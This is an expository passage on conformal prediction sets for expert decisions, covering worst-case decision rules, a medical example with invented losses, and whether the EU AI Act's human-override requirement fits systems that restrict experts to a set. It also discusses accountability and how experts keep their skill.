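Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, show that prediction sets suit people who want protection against bad outcomes, in the sense of getting the best result they can count on in a share 1 − α of cases. In finance, this goal is called "value at risk". The rule for using a set is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. Kiyani and colleagues prove that with well-designed sets, this rule does as well as any policy based on full knowledge of the probabilities.

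The proof starts from the best policy for this goal, which gives each patient a treatment and a minimum result to count on. For each patient, the set is made up of every diagnosis for which that treatment achieves at least the minimum. The treatment reaches the minimum in at least 1 − α of cases, so the set contains the true diagnosis at least that often. A doctor who sees only this set can pick the same treatment and be sure of the same minimum whenever the set contains the true diagnosis, so the set keeps all the information needed for this goal.

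These sets group diagnoses by how well the same treatment works for them, so they can differ from sets based on the classifier's scores alone. They also need not be nested. The methods in earlier sections for learning α from experts' answers relied on nesting, so a designer can't simply apply them here.

Value at risk has a serious gap, because it ignores how bad the remaining cases are. A policy that kills 5% of patients can have the same value at risk, at α = 0.05, as one that gives them a mild headache. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* instead minimises the average loss under the worst probabilities that the coverage level allows. For each action, this is

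worst average loss = I + α × max(0, O − I)

where I is the action's largest loss for any label inside the set and O is its largest loss for any label outside. The formula holds because the worst possibility puts as much probability as allowed, α, on the most harmful label outside the set and the rest on the most harmful one inside. If nothing outside is worse, the second term vanishes.

Suppose a patient has a severe headache and the system, with α = 0.05, returns {migraine, tension headache}. The invented losses below include cost, discomfort and harm to health.

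| | Migraine | Tension headache | Brain haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers at home | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Urgent scan | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A doctor who considers only the diseases in the set will send the patient home, because the worst loss is then 2 at home and 5 with a scan. But if there is a 5% chance that the patient has the disease outside the set, the worst average loss is 2 + 0.05 × 998 = 51.9 at home and 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 5.25 with a scan. The doctor should therefore order the scan, even though the set is probably right.

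The formula gives a worst case, because it allows for the whole 5% being haemorrhages. If the doctor knows that the true rate of haemorrhage among patients with this set is one in 200, the average loss at home could still be as high as 2 + 0.005 × 998 = 7.0, so the scan remains the better choice. At one in 1,000, the average loss is at most 3.0, and the doctor should send the patient home. The break-even rate is about 0.3%. The doctor can't tell from the coverage rate alone whether the true rate is above or below that, and a hospital that applied the formula without knowing the true rate might scan almost everyone.

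The theory also assumes that sets reach their target coverage for every type of patient, which conformal prediction doesn't guarantee. The researchers therefore tested the rule on chest X-rays with ordinary conformal coverage. With moderate losses, considering labels outside the set slightly increased the average loss but reduced critical mistakes, such as doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia. When they made the loss from severe mismatches ten times as large, the rule based only on labels in the set did much worse at larger values of α, while the new rule remained stable and led to almost no critical mistakes.

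A strict system can accommodate this if it restricts only the diagnosis. The headache patient's doctor would have to record migraine or tension headache but could still order the scan, which could reveal the haemorrhage. If the label automatically determines the treatment, the restriction removes that safeguard. Under the formula, someone who knows only the set and cares only about naming the right label never has a reason to choose outside it. The case for doing so therefore depends on some errors being more harmful than others or on the expert's private knowledge.

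### When the classifier outgrows the expert

In a strict system, a second label is worth showing only if the expert can use it. Suppose the classifier gives its top label a probability of p₁ and the next one p₂, these probabilities are correct, and the expert is equally good at recognising either when both are on offer. Adding the second label gains correct answers when it is the truth and loses some when the top label is. The gain is larger only if

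the expert's accuracy between the two labels > p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

The classifier gives the dog picture 0.50 for cat and 0.30 for dog, so including the second label helps only if the expert can tell cats from dogs more than 62.5% of the time. If a better classifier gave its top label 0.97 and the next one 0.02, the expert would have to be right more than 98% of the time. So as classifiers improve and experts don't, a second label helps in fewer cases. The most accurate sets shrink to one label, which the expert only has to confirm.

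In the simulations by Straitouri and colleagues, the weakest expert added only one percentage point to the accuracy of a 90% accurate classifier. The wildfire players did best when the agent decided almost everything. But a strong classifier doesn't necessarily make the expert redundant. In the same simulations, an expert as accurate as the classifier added eight points because the two made different mistakes.

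If experts must choose from prediction sets that always contain one label, the classifier makes every decision. A hospital's records would still attribute each diagnosis to a doctor, although the doctor never had a choice. This is a problem even if the diagnoses are excellent, because patients and managers may believe that a person has checked them independently. The system also stops producing evidence about its own errors, because an expert who sees a dog cannot record the disagreement if the only option is "cat". The hospital would need to collect some diagnoses made without the system to find out whether experts still notice anything that the classifier misses.

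### Does the law require a right to override?

A purely strict system may conflict with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, systems that the Act classes as "high-risk" must allow human oversight while they operate, in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context. Under the detailed wording from before the 2026 amendments, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people in charge of oversight must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure.

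The rule covers only high-risk systems. These include many AI products that need an outside safety assessment, such as diagnostic software that counts as a medical device. They also include systems for certain listed uses, such as grading exams, screening job applicants and triaging emergency patients.

The original Act applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The consolidated text of July 2026 includes the amendments, so the duties probably don't apply yet.

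A system that always forces the expert to choose from the set would be hard to reconcile with this wording. If the set is {cat}, the expert has to answer "cat" and cannot disregard the output. Letting the expert turn the system off for individual cases probably solves the problem, since the Act accepts a decision not to use the system as an alternative to overriding its output. A switch reserved for extreme circumstances is less likely to solve it, because the wording covers any particular situation.

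A provider could also let someone else override the choice. The Act refers to the people in charge of oversight, who need not be the ones choosing the label. A hospital could require junior doctors to choose from the set and let a senior doctor reverse the result. This would work only if the senior doctor saw the case itself and had time to judge it, because it would be hard to tell from the final labels alone which ones to reverse.

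The provider could also argue that oversight has to be proportionate and that overrides reduce accuracy. The Act also recognises that human judgment fails, since it requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on AI. But it responds by making them aware of the problem and giving them the power to intervene, which a strict system removes. Evidence from one experiment with photographs seems a weak basis for an exception in a hospital.

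### Who is responsible, and who stays skilled?

Strict systems make it easier to trace mistakes. In the invented example with α = 0.05, the expert gets 126 of 1,000 cases wrong. In 50 of these, the set did not contain the correct answer, so the responsibility lies with whoever built the system and chose α. In the other 76, the set contained the correct answer but the expert picked another. With free advice, the same wrong answer may come from a bad recommendation, from trusting it too much, or from both.

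This division works only if hospitals and courts apply it. The doctor's name is on all 126 diagnoses, and the patient may never learn which options the system offered. The second group isn't entirely the doctor's fault either, because a set can contain a very tempting wrong label. Doctors also have a duty to their patients, and a doctor who is convinced that the diagnosis is missing from the list can hardly treat the patient for a disease they don't believe in, regardless of who is recorded as responsible. A box for recording disagreement would document the doctor's opinion and help designers find failures, but it wouldn't help the patient unless someone acted on it in time.

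Shortlists could also either improve or erode experts' skill. Straitouri and colleagues argue that a shortlist reduces mental effort and lets experts focus where they most need to. Someone who spends all day distinguishing psoriasis from eczema may become very good at it, particularly if they learn the right answers afterwards. A list of several labels also gives the expert more to practise than a single recommendation, which they can just accept.

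Choosing from a list is a different skill from thinking of the diagnosis yourself. A doctor who has used short lists for years may struggle when given the full list, which happens in the cases that are hardest for the classifier. An off-switch has the same weakness, because it helps only if the expert can still do the job without the system.

A system that adapts to its users could make this worse. In the simulations, weaker experts did best with smaller sets. If experts lose skill and the designer then re-optimises α, the system will offer them fewer options, which gives them less practice and may weaken them further. Every update would improve accuracy in the short run, so the problem wouldn't show up in the accuracy figures. None of the studies followed experts long enough to show whether this happens. Asking experts for their own list first, as in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*,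 would keep them practising on every case, but it would take up the time that a shortlist is supposed to save.
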